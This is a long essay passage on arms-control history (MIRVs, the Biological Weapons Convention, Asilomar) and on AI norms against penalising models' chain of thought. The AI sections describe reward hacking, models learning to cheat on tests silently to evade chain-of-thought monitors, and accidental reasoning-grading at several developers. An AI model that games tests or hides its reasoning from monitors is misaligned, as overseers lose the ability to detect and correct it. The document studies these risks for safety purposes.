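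Nixon dismissed Smith's plan as a propaganda gimmick, but he asked General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether stopping tests for a year would bother him. Wheeler said it would, because the United States couldn't yet be satisfied with its missiles and the Soviets might be satisfied with theirs. Nixon then asked whether MIRVs mattered because they could hit additional targets, and Wheeler answered, "Targets." The Pentagon stressed a different reason in public. The ability to hit more targets made the weapon more attractive to its owner and more alarming to its rival.

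US officials disagreed about how the two sides' progress compared. The Soviet Union had been testing its large SS-9 missile with three warheads since 1968. If these were already MIRVs, a ban on testing would come too late. According to the History News Network's *The Appalling Story of the Nixon Administration's Decision to Bully the CIA*, CIA director Richard Helms spent much of 1969 trying to convince the White House that they weren't, until it pressed him to water down his agency's estimates. Foster told Congress that the Soviets might deploy the three-warhead missile without any more flight tests. Krepon's *Why MIRV?* confirms that the tests were only forerunners of MIRVs. Exaggerating Soviet progress made restraint look pointless when it would have been most useful.

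The United States finally proposed a ban on MIRVs in April 1970, at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). It wanted to forbid testing and deployment, but not production, and it demanded on-site inspections. The Soviet Union proposed to forbid production and deployment, but not testing, and refused inspections. Each proposal suited the country that made it, because the Americans had almost finished testing and could have gone on building MIRVs for storage, while the Soviets still needed tests to catch up.

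Kieninger concludes that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, demanded inspections so that Moscow would refuse the offer but Congress would see that one had been made. The government's *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) instead blamed the Soviet counterproposal and called inspections essential. But Kissinger's memoirs support Kieninger. In a passage that Michael Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), Kissinger wrote that the offer would provide "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations". Krepon adds that the conditions also covered Soviet air-defence missiles and the dismantling of early-warning radars. Kieninger admits that nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted a sincere offer, because Nixon never let Smith make one.

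In another chapter of the book by Krepon and colleagues, Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that American leaders wanted MIRVs mainly for foreign policy reasons. The leaders feared that allies and opponents would think the United States was falling behind, and the Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year. This is a good objection to banning MIRVs alone. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, said at the June meeting that a ban should come with a limit on the number of missiles. Smith's plan contained such a limit, so the objection doesn't explain why Nixon wouldn't let him propose it.

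### Why the time for a ban ran out

A country has to flight-test a new missile many times before relying on it, and its rivals can watch the tests with radar and satellites. Once the missile is in its silo, a cover hides the warheads, so satellite images can't show whether there is one or a dozen. The only sure check would be to remove the cover in front of a foreign inspector. Spiers therefore advised in March 1970 that nobody could adequately verify a ban on deployment alone, and that any agreement would have to centre on flight tests.

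The House subcommittee called the end of successful testing the "point of no return". After that, a rival has to act as if the missiles are going into silos, whether or not they are. In October 1969 it found no firm evidence that either side had reached this point, but the United States finished its tests the following summer.

Even a ban on testing would have had gaps. Witnesses told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that the Soviets might fire only one warhead from a multiple-warhead system, launch from deep inside their territory, or hide a test in a cloud of radar-reflecting chaff. Wheeler suggested that they could test on a shorter-range missile. To close these gaps, Spiers wanted to ban flight tests of every kind of multiple warhead, as well as manoeuvrable warheads and some decoys. Both countries would also have announced their launches in advance and used agreed ranges. Banning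 MIRVs reliably would have meant also banning several less dangerous things that looked like them.

In December 1970 an advisory committee chaired by the former diplomat John McCloy warned Nixon that perhaps the last chance to stop Soviet MIRVs was "rapidly slipping away". The committee thought inspections would add little confidence. It wanted an immediate ban on flight tests, even though American testing was complete, because the ban would freeze the Soviet programme at a primitive level. Kissinger (1970) replied that Soviet negotiators had been "extremely coy" and had shown no sign of serious interest.

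By then the Soviets had little reason to want a flight-test ban, because it would have stopped them from catching up while the Americans kept a weapon they had already proved. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled Kissinger joking that Moscow was smart to suggest banning something it didn't have and the Americans did. A ban would have been easiest to check while both sides still needed to test, but that was also when the United States expected to gain the most from its lead.

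### What the Soviet response cost

The United States deployed MIRVs on land in 1970 and on submarines in 1971. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Smith had warned three years earlier that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels", and the limit on launchers did make extra warheads more attractive.

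The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVs in 1974. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) uses documents from Soviet archives to count almost 500 Soviet land-based missiles with multiple warheads by 1978–79, carrying more than 3,000 warheads. American land-based missiles carried about 2,200. The United States still led in strategic warheads overall, but it had lost its lead on land, where MIRVs were most dangerous.

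Kissinger had tried to prevent this in 1973. One option in his *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* would have kept MIRVs off Soviet land-based missiles while the Americans kept theirs. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, flatly rejected it. Kieninger reports that Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In November 1974 the two countries agreed that each could have up to 1,320 launchers with multiple warheads, a limit far too high to stop the build-up.

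The critics of 1969 predicted the number of Soviet warheads quite well, but they and later American analysts were less accurate about what those warheads could do. By the late 1970s many in Washington believed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of America's land-based missiles with as few as 210 of its own. American intelligence assumed that half the warheads from the newest Soviet missiles would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. In Podvig's documents, the figure is about 350 to 430 metres. A silo is much more likely to survive a miss of that size, and Podvig calculates that even around 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the strength attributed to it around 1981. By then the United States had responded to the supposed threat with two new missiles, the MX and the Trident II. Nobody launched the first strike that MIRVs made more tempting,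 so the harm was a decade of fear and expensive weapons.

Kissinger said in December 1974 that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Five years later he told the Senate that the United States and the Soviet Union would both have been better off without MIRVs. He already knew of the danger in July 1970, when he described to Nixon how Soviet MIRVs would threaten American missiles, in a memorandum mentioned by Arms Control Wonk. The Senate had also raised the problem by an overwhelming vote, as the former senator Edmund Muskie pointed out in *Kissinger the Revisionist* (Los Angeles Times, 1987).

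The two governments returned to the idea of a ban after the Cold War. The START II treaty, signed in January 1993, would have forbidden multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but not on submarine-launched ones. It never took effect. Russia had made its approval conditional on the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences remaining in force, and it abandoned START II when the United States left that treaty in 2002. By 2016 land-based missiles with multiple warheads carried most of Russia's strategic warheads, and China had begun to deploy its own. By then, Krepon and colleagues saw no realistic prospect of a ban.

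### Biological weapons and a treaty without inspectors

The United States had made biological weapons since the Second World War. In the 1960s its forces released live agents over the Pacific, and the trials indicated that such weapons could infect people across a very large area. Even so, on 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced them and limited American work to defences such as vaccines. He extended the decision to toxins a few months later, and the army had destroyed its stocks by 1973.

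In *A Farewell to Germs*, his 2002 history of the decision, Jonathan Tucker describes a government that had more doubts about the weapons' usefulness than about their deadliness. Infected soldiers might fight on for days before falling ill, and a change of wind could carry the agent the wrong way. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were also cheap, so by perfecting them Americans might have shown poorer countries how to threaten a superpower. In terms of the earlier two-company example, the gain from being the only one to use the technique was too small to justify the danger, so the United States had reason to stop regardless of what its rivals did.

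The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, turned this restraint into a general ban. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents and toxins except in types and quantities they can justify for peaceful or protective purposes. The exception is necessary because researchers need dangerous microbes to make vaccines, but it means the same fermenter can be legal or illegal depending on its owner's intent. The treaty has no inspection system. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government wouldn't accept inspections, and Western governments settled for a treaty without them partly because they thought cheating would bring little military benefit.

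The Soviet leadership evidently thought otherwise. Soon after signing, it expanded its programme through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Some of them later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

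An earlier clue came in April 1979, when people began dying of anthrax near a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but couldn't prove it, and some Western scientists found the official explanation plausible. The question stayed open until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the military was responsible, and a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson was able to investigate there.

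Meselson and colleagues published their findings in 1994 as *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. They identified at least 66 people who had died, and used interviews and records to work out where the victims had been during the day in early April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Farther along the same line, sheep and cattle had died in villages up to about 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in this direction on 2 April. Contaminated meat is unlikely to have caused deaths in this pattern. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples from the authorities, and these showed that victims had breathed in the bacteria. The team estimated that the laboratory might have released less than a gram of spores.

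Together, the wind, the map and the tissue make a very strong case. But proving it took a deadly accident, two brave doctors and the collapse of the Soviet state, and a ban should not be designed to rely on such luck.

On balance the treaty seems to have been worthwhile, but mainly because the countries that kept it gave up so little. The United States lost almost nothing by signing, because it had already renounced biological weapons for its own reasons. The treaty failed to stop the Soviet programme, the largest in history, and it may have made Western governments less watchful. But the Soviet Union would probably have had a programme without the treaty too, and other countries would have had less reason not to start one. The treaty also forced Moscow to hide its work and gave other governments a rule to hold Russia to when the truth came out.

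A technique with great military or commercial value would be a harder case, because those who kept an uninspected ban would give up much more. The Soviet example also shows that it is risky to assume a rival is only as tempted as oneself, since American doubts about the weapons did not make them less attractive in Moscow. Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would be unlikely to catch cheats and might expose military and commercial secrets.

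### Recombinant DNA and a danger nobody had seen

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism, join it to DNA from another and copy the result in bacteria. Any laboratory that used the method could expect to make discoveries quickly. But the bacterium was usually *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and the biochemist Paul Berg planned to give it genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Nobody knew whether such a bacterium could escape, survive and give people cancer, and Berg put the experiment off after colleagues objected.

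In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. They also asked for extra caution with animal DNA in general, but sought no limits on other uses of the method. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

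The letter also called for a conference to decide what should follow the pause. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They agreed to replace the pause with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. Low-risk experiments needed only good laboratory practice, while high-risk ones required airlocks and filtered air. Researchers would also use bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory, so that an escape would be less dangerous. A few experiments, such as those with genes from highly dangerous microbes, remained off limits.

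The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment. For some experiments they also required bacteria so weak that no more than about one in 100 million would preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. A scientist who ignored the rules could lose NIH funding.

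Researchers then studied how serious the danger was. At a workshop in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to accidentally turn into a germ that could cause an epidemic. NIH scientists put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria, and exposed mice to them. In 1979 they reported that the virus's DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. The experiments covered only a few combinations of genes and hosts, so they couldn't rule out every danger, but the results showed that the feared harm was much less likely than it had seemed. From 1979 the NIH relaxed its rules in stages, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions.

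Several things helped the pause hold. It lasted about eight months and left researchers plenty of other work. Few laboratories had mastered the method, their leaders knew each other, and anyone who broke the rules would have had to publish the results to benefit from them. Laboratory workers would probably have been the first victims of an accident, so scientists bore part of the risk. There was also almost no commercial competition, since Genentech, the first company founded to exploit the method, did not start until 1976.

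Scientists followed the rules less strictly once recombinant DNA promised profits. In 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing rivals to copy the gene for insulin, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. In a 2008 essay for *Nature*, Berg advised publicly funded scientists to settle the rules for a new technology early, because once corporate researchers dominate a field "it will simply be too late".

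Critics thought the biologists had kept the discussion too narrow. The organisers of Asilomar left biological warfare and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda and concentrated on laboratory accidents. In his 1982 history, *Genetic Alchemy*, Sheldon Krimsky argued that this choice turned a social question into a technical one, which scientists could then answer among themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, intervened in 1976, halting the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months while a panel of residents studied them.

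A wider agenda would probably have prevented the Asilomar organisers from getting any agreement in four days. The rules dealt well with the accidents participants feared, but did nothing about people who intended harm. While the organisers were designing safer bacteria, Soviet scientists were starting to use the same methods to make germs that resisted antibiotics.

### Where the comparisons with AI break down

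*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Mauricio Baker, 2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, checking compliance with rules on AI could be about as manageable as it is for nuclear weapons. The argument depends on inspecting the chips that large AI projects need, so it applies less well to a ban on a method. Some people argue that AI rules are easier to set before a model is trained, but AI has no obvious equivalent of the flight test to show outsiders when little time is left to do so.

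*Governing Dual-Use Technologies* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines the Biological Weapons Convention among five sets of international rules, and one of its main lessons for AI is the need for robust verification. The comparison is a sound warning about secret programmes, but a poor guide to how much AI developers would give up by restraining themselves. The United States renounced biological weapons that its own officials didn't much want, while AI developers compete over methods that they want very much.

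The Future of Life Institute invited the comparison with recombinant DNA by holding a conference on AI at Asilomar in 2017. Attendees drew up 23 principles, one of which is that AI developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Unlike Berg's letter, the principles didn't name any experiment that researchers should postpone, and no agency like the NIH was prepared to withhold money from those who ignored the principles. Some participants also worked for companies that were already competing to build more capable AI.

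## Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

The United States could renounce biological weapons without a treaty because it gained little from them. AI developers seem to have renounced one training method for a similar reason. During reinforcement learning, a developer can score a model's chain of thought as well as its result, and deduct points for objectionable thoughts such as a plan to cheat. The model then writes fewer of them. No law or agreement forbids this, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all say they avoid it because the penalty may remove the evidence of misbehaviour without stopping it.

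### How a penalty can teach concealment

Suppose a model earns 1 point if a program it writes passes a set of tests. An honest attempt at a hard problem passes one time in five, so it earns 0.2 points on average. The model can also write a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. This program passes every time, so it earns 1 point. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking. If only the result counts, training reinforces the shortcut equally whether or not the model mentions it in its reasoning.

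Now suppose the developer takes off 0.9 points whenever a grader finds a plan to cheat in the chain of thought. Open cheating then earns 0.1 points, less than honest work. But silent cheating still earns 1 point, five times as much as honest work, so training favours it. A heavier penalty doesn't help, because it applies only when the grader finds a plan to cheat. If the developer measures cheating by reading the chain of thought, it will also wrongly conclude that the training worked.

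The penalty can still reduce cheating if the model can't work out the shortcut without written reasoning, or if it never cheats during training without mentioning it, since training can only reinforce behaviour that occurs. It is safer to target the cheating itself, for example by changing the tests so that the shortcut fails.

OpenAI published the best-known warning in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Bowen Baker and colleagues. In a later post, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), the company says that rewarding a model for reasoning that looks well behaved could lead it "to omit incriminating thoughts when misbehaving", and that its earlier research showed this can happen. (CoT stands for chain of thought and RL for reinforcement learning.)

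More recently, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to pass the programming tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its notes. They then picked a version that often failed hidden tests and concealed this in its notes. A monitor that read only the notes caught 1.4% of its cheating. Because the researchers selected this version for its concealment, the result may not be typical of such training.

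### Google's accidental penalty

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Nobody was trying to produce concealment. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model.

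During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the run began with 100 shortcuts, 11 of them silent, and shortcuts increased in line with the telltale features, it ended with 126, about 46 of them silent. Silent cheating would have roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed cheating would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% fall was therefore mostly a change in vocabulary. A developer who tracked only the words would have thought that cheating had more than halved, when it had probably risen by a quarter.

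Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. The model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence in the first run. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra cheating, because models often find more shortcuts as training goes on. One small run also can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model. But the result fits the theory well, partly because the model already cheated silently some of the time, so training had silent cheating to reinforce.

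### Accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Other developers have made similar mistakes while training models they later released. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed in an alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given the scoring code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer's graphical interface, office work, and some science and mathematics. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thought it plausible that it had affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its reasoning down.

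Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) lists two more such cases at the company. An earlier error exposed less than 0.01% of the samples for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Graders also saw the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear internally whether it wanted to prevent this. Later in 2026, Anthropic reported another leak affecting at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Webull, a financial platform that summarised the disclosure, the company was introducing controls meant to bring the figure below 0.1%.

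OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that it had also accidentally let graders see models' reasoning during training. A new automated system had searched its past training runs and found that this affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, several "Instant" models and two smaller ones. The company found "no clear reductions" in monitorability, but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Redwood Research, a safety organisation that saw an early draft, mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026). Letting graders see the reasoning made no easily measured difference to their scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect. These results are strong evidence against a large change in how the models reason. They probably differ from Google's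 because a grader that can see the reasoning may still ignore it, whereas Google's penalty targeted shortcuts.

But the tests could have missed a rarer change. Redwood imagines a model that mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and loses points each time. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts by GPT-5.4 Thinking, so this would happen in about 15 attempts per million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model might learn to stop mentioning such goals while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood put the chance that the training had suppressed signs of this kind at perhaps 3%. It couldn't calculate a firm limit, partly because OpenAI treats the size of its training runs as a commercial secret.

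### What developers have promised

The accidents broke a norm that was never very strict on paper. Its main public statements differ in how much they ask of developers:

| Who | When | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | July 2025 | Developers should "consider the impact of development decisions on CoT monitorability" | Accepting a small loss of monitorability for much better alignment |
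| Frontier Model Forum | January 2026 | "All else equal, prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice'" | Other considerations may override the preference |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | "We do not train against any chains-of-thought or activations-based monitoring" | Two stated exceptions, one of them the technical error |
| OpenAI | May 2026 | "We still aim to avoid grading model CoTs during RL training" | An aim, which an accident doesn't contradict |

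The 2025 paper had authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, but they wrote as individuals and didn't commit their companies to anything. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account, but not to stop grading reasoning. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

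The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, went further in its *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It called its recommendations "industry norms" and said developers should avoid training the chain of thought for any purpose other than improving outputs and actions. It qualified this with "where appropriate", and said future research might show that supervising the reasoning is right even if it makes the reasoning harder to monitor.

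The companies' own statements sound firmer. In December 2025 Anthropic added a paragraph to its documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that it was still "refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". Within five months it was reporting the errors in later models. Its April statement is also narrower than it may seem, because it concerns training against monitors that read the reasoning. On the reasoning itself, Anthropic says only that it does not "generally" train models in ways that directly reward them for making their reasoning look a particular way. The other exception it states is that filters that could read the reasoning had screened some training examples from earlier models.

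None of these statements covers every way training can clean up a model's written reasoning. When a developer rewards polite or harmless answers, the effect can spread to the chain of thought, since the same network writes both. Developers also train new models on text from older ones, which can pass on the older models' habit of concealing their reasoning. Redwood thinks both effects may well matter more than OpenAI's accidents, and warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on direct grading. Its researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models write down considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, mainly because of indirect pressures like these.

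### Why the norm spread without a treaty

The simplest explanation is that a developer gains little, if anything, from penalising bad thoughts. Customers pay for answers, and a model whose reasoning reads better doesn't necessarily write better programs. The developer also loses a way of catching its own model's mistakes. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls monitorability an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy for this reason. A company therefore has reason to avoid the technique whatever its rivals do.

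The wording of the promises supports this explanation. Anthropic offered to slow down or pause only if other developers did the same, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI attached such a condition to its policy on reasoning. Companies that feared falling behind would probably have included one.

Research also seems to have removed much of the temptation to penalise a model for mentioning cheating in its notes. The model may continue to cheat without mentioning it. A developer that did not know this could easily believe that the penalty would solve the problem, and its own statistics might appear to confirm this. Publishing an experiment can therefore partly replace a ban, but only when the technique harms its user as well as everyone else.

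If the public could read a model's reasoning, its developer might still gain from penalising embarrassing passages, which would otherwise drive away customers or bring lawsuits. The Frontier Model Forum declined to recommend publishing the chain of thought because it feared this pressure, and Korbak and colleagues made no recommendation either way. Keeping the reasoning private gives developers less reason to penalise it, but also makes it harder for outsiders to notice when a developer has started doing so.

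The accidents show that following a norm takes some effort, even when a developer gives up little by doing so. Redwood estimated that a few hours' work would have uncovered the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before it reached Mythos Preview, and that a fairly reliable system of checks would have taken a couple of person-weeks. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 will miss the problem only about once in 4,000 tries. The smaller error in Opus 4.6 would have been much harder to find, since a sample that size would have caught it at most 1% of the time. Anthropic's safety case for its models didn't depend much on reading their reasoning, so Redwood thinks protecting it wasn't a top priority there. A company with little to gain from breaking a norm may also have too little reason to check carefully that it is following it.

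Outsiders could hardly have made up for this. When Redwood criticised Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake in several released models, which it learned only when its new system searched the old runs. Even after the disclosure, Redwood said the published evidence would be "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumed that OpenAI was choosing facts to suit its case. Everything the public knows about these accidents comes from the developers that had them. Their openness is a good sign, but it is no evidence about developers that don't look for such errors or don't report them.

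Developers have not had a strong incentive to break the norm against grading a model's reasoning. In 2022 and 2023, some researchers at leading laboratories promoted grading each step of the reasoning, partly because they thought it safer than grading only results. The method became less popular largely because training on results produced more capable models. Leaving reasoning ungraded was therefore already the competitive choice when developers began to praise it. If grading the reasoning started to produce much better models, they might drop the norm as quickly as they adopted it.

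Developers are already tempted in this way to shorten reasoning. A model that writes less costs less to run, and the saving remains when every developer does the same. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach correct answers with fewer words. After 200 training steps, another AI model's rating of how complete and readable its reasoning was fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on a set of difficult science questions. The loss was modest, but the training didn't penalise any particular thought, and a developer could defend it as ordinary cost-cutting. The Frontier Model Forum's wording seems to discourage training models to reason more briefly merely to save money. It is less clear whether a policy against "grading" the chain of thought forbids scoring it on length.

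### Training that makes reasoning more informative

The best argument against prohibiting all training on the chain of thought is that some of it may improve monitorability. A developer could use a simple method that rewards the model whenever a monitor correctly predicts its behaviour from its chain of thought, but Anwar and colleagues report that earlier attempts at this brought limited and inconsistent gains. Their own method doesn't use a monitor's judgments, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

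Instead, the method rewards notes that help to predict the answer. The model tackles the same problem several times, producing a set of notes and an answer each time. The training program then calculates how likely each answer is after its own notes, compared with the average over all the sets of notes:

reward = (1/L) × [log P(answer | its own notes) − log (average of P(answer | each set of notes))]

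Here L is the length of the answer in tokens. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own notes and 0.1 after each of three other sets. The average across all four is 0.275, so the answer is about 2.9 times as likely after its own notes as on average, and the reward is positive. If the answer were equally likely after all four sets, its notes would contain no information specific to it and the reward would be zero. A model could try to raise its score by inventing a private code, so the method also penalises it for changing which answers it gives after the same notes.

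Anwar and colleagues tried this on the Qwen model that had learned to conceal its cheating. The monitor's detection rate rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, and its false alarm rate from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the safeguard against private codes, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but raised false alarms on 20.1% of the other attempts. Longer notes don't explain the improvement, because rewarding length alone produced notes of about the same length and a detection rate of only 3.9%. In the model trained to write less, the method restored 56% of the lost monitorability on the science questions and kept 80% of the saving in length. It restored only 24% of the lost monitorability on problems from a mathematics competition.

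Training repaired some of the damage, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the Qwen model's cheating. That model is also far smaller than the ones whose concealment would be most dangerous. Anwar and colleagues accept that, under any training objective, a model might learn to write convincing notes while keeping the ability to hide things. A developer that relied on the method too soon could end up with reasoning that looks more informative but is still misleading when it matters most.

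The results affect how a binding version of the norm should be worded. A ban on penalising objectionable thoughts would still allow this kind of repair, but a ban on using the chain of thought in any reward would forbid it. The narrower ban would be harder to enforce, because an inspector would have to establish what the reward measures as well as whether the scoring code can read the chain of thought.

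## Looped transformers in OpenAI's Astra

A developer gives up very little by leaving its models' reasoning ungraded, but it might give up more by avoiding looped transformers, because looping lets a model do more computation on each token without storing more layers. Press coverage of Astra suggested an enormous commercial reward, but the published measurements show a much more modest benefit.

### How looping works

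Nanbeige4.2-3B is a small Chinese model with 22 layers that anyone has been able to download since July 2026. An ordinary transformer runs its layers once for each token. Nanbeige feeds the output of layer 22 back into layer 1 and runs all 22 layers again, so each token gets 44 layer passes. Each layer performs the same operations both times, but on different inputs.

Repeating an operation can achieve much more than performing it once. For example, one can approximate the square root of 2 by starting with 1 and repeatedly averaging the current number with 2 divided by that number. The first round gives 1.5, the second about 1.4167 and the third about 1.4142, which is correct to four decimal places. Running more rounds doesn't make the rule take up more space. Similarly, training a looped transformer is a search for layers that improve a prediction when they run again.

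The idea of looping layers goes back to *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani and colleagues, 2018), which repeated a single layer and could stop sooner on some tokens than on others. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, a model with two opening layers, four layers that repeat and two closing layers. The number of loops varied at random during training, with an average of 32, so that anyone running the finished model could choose how many to use. At 64 loops, its eight stored layers give 2 + 4 × 64 + 2 = 260 layer passes.

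In a looped transformer, the repetition ends when the model produces its next token. Some other networks carry a hidden state from each token to the next, across a whole task. Suppose a 22-layer model writes 1,000 tokens. If it runs through its layers twice per token, it can do at most 44 layers' worth of dependent steps without going through written text. If it passed its final internal state into the first layer for the next token, the chain of hidden steps could grow to 22,000 layers. Many safety researchers call this second kind of design "neuralese", and *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about a dangerous AI race, imagines a developer adopting it in March 2027.

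Researchers are already experimenting with that design on a small scale. *Full-Bandwidth Transformer* (2026) describes a model that combines the previous token's final state with the token it has just written. In a base model with one billion parameters (the numbers set during training), this shortened the written reasoning on maths problems without reducing accuracy. The shortening disappeared once the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

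A looped transformer can still write a chain of thought, and OpenAI monitors Astra's. Kahn's claim that the final answer is a looped transformer's only readable output is therefore wrong for Astra.

### What looping saves

Looping's clearest saving is in memory, because Nanbeige needs about 43% less memory to store than an ordinary model with 44 separate layers of the same size. About a quarter of Nanbeige's 3 billion parameters convert tokens into numbers and back, which leaves about 2.25 billion in its layers. The ordinary model would need 4.5 billion parameters in its layers and 5.25 billion in total.

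Looping doesn't reduce the arithmetic, because both models carry out 44 layer passes per token. It also doesn't shrink the key-value cache, which stores the intermediate results that let a model look back at earlier tokens, because each pass adds its own entries. Nanbeige's developers tried making the two passes share one set of entries, which halved the cache, but the model performed worse.

Looping can also improve accuracy, though it takes more computing. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters, but with many loops it does as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with about 50 billion. Its scores on a test of common-sense sentence completion levelled off after about eight loops, while its scores on school maths and programming kept rising with more. *Beyond Parameters* (2025) helps explain the difference. In its experiments, looping barely changed how much information a model could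 memorise but improved results on maths problems with several steps. Looping therefore seems to help a model use the information it has stored, rather than store more.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, helped develop a family of looped models called Ouro. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) reports that Ouro models with up to 2.6 billion parameters match ordinary models with up to 12 billion on many tests, a saving of 78% in parameters. But the larger Ouro model runs its 48 layers four times, which takes about as much arithmetic as running a 10-billion-parameter model once, so it saves at most about 13% of the computing. The Ouro models were also trained on different data from the ordinary models, so looping may not fully explain the result.

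These results make it hard to believe Kahn's figure of 50% to 90% less computing power, for which the article names no study. The figure would make sense as a saving in memory. A stack of layers that runs N times needs only 1/N as many parameters as N separate stacks of the same size, a saving of 50% for two loops and 90% for ten. Kahn or a source may have confused memory with computing power.

*SMELT* (2026), a study from September, tests more fairly whether looping saves computing. It ran the middle half of a model's layers twice, made the layers narrower to offset the extra computing, and added parameters elsewhere to replace those lost. The looped and ordinary models then had about the same size, cache and computing per token. The study estimates that looping needed 6.8 to 18 per cent less computing to train a model to the same standard. At that rate, a $100 million training run would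 cost between $82 million and $93 million. The estimate comes from curves fitted to models with up to 54 billion parameters, so the saving in a model the size of Astra could be larger or smaller.

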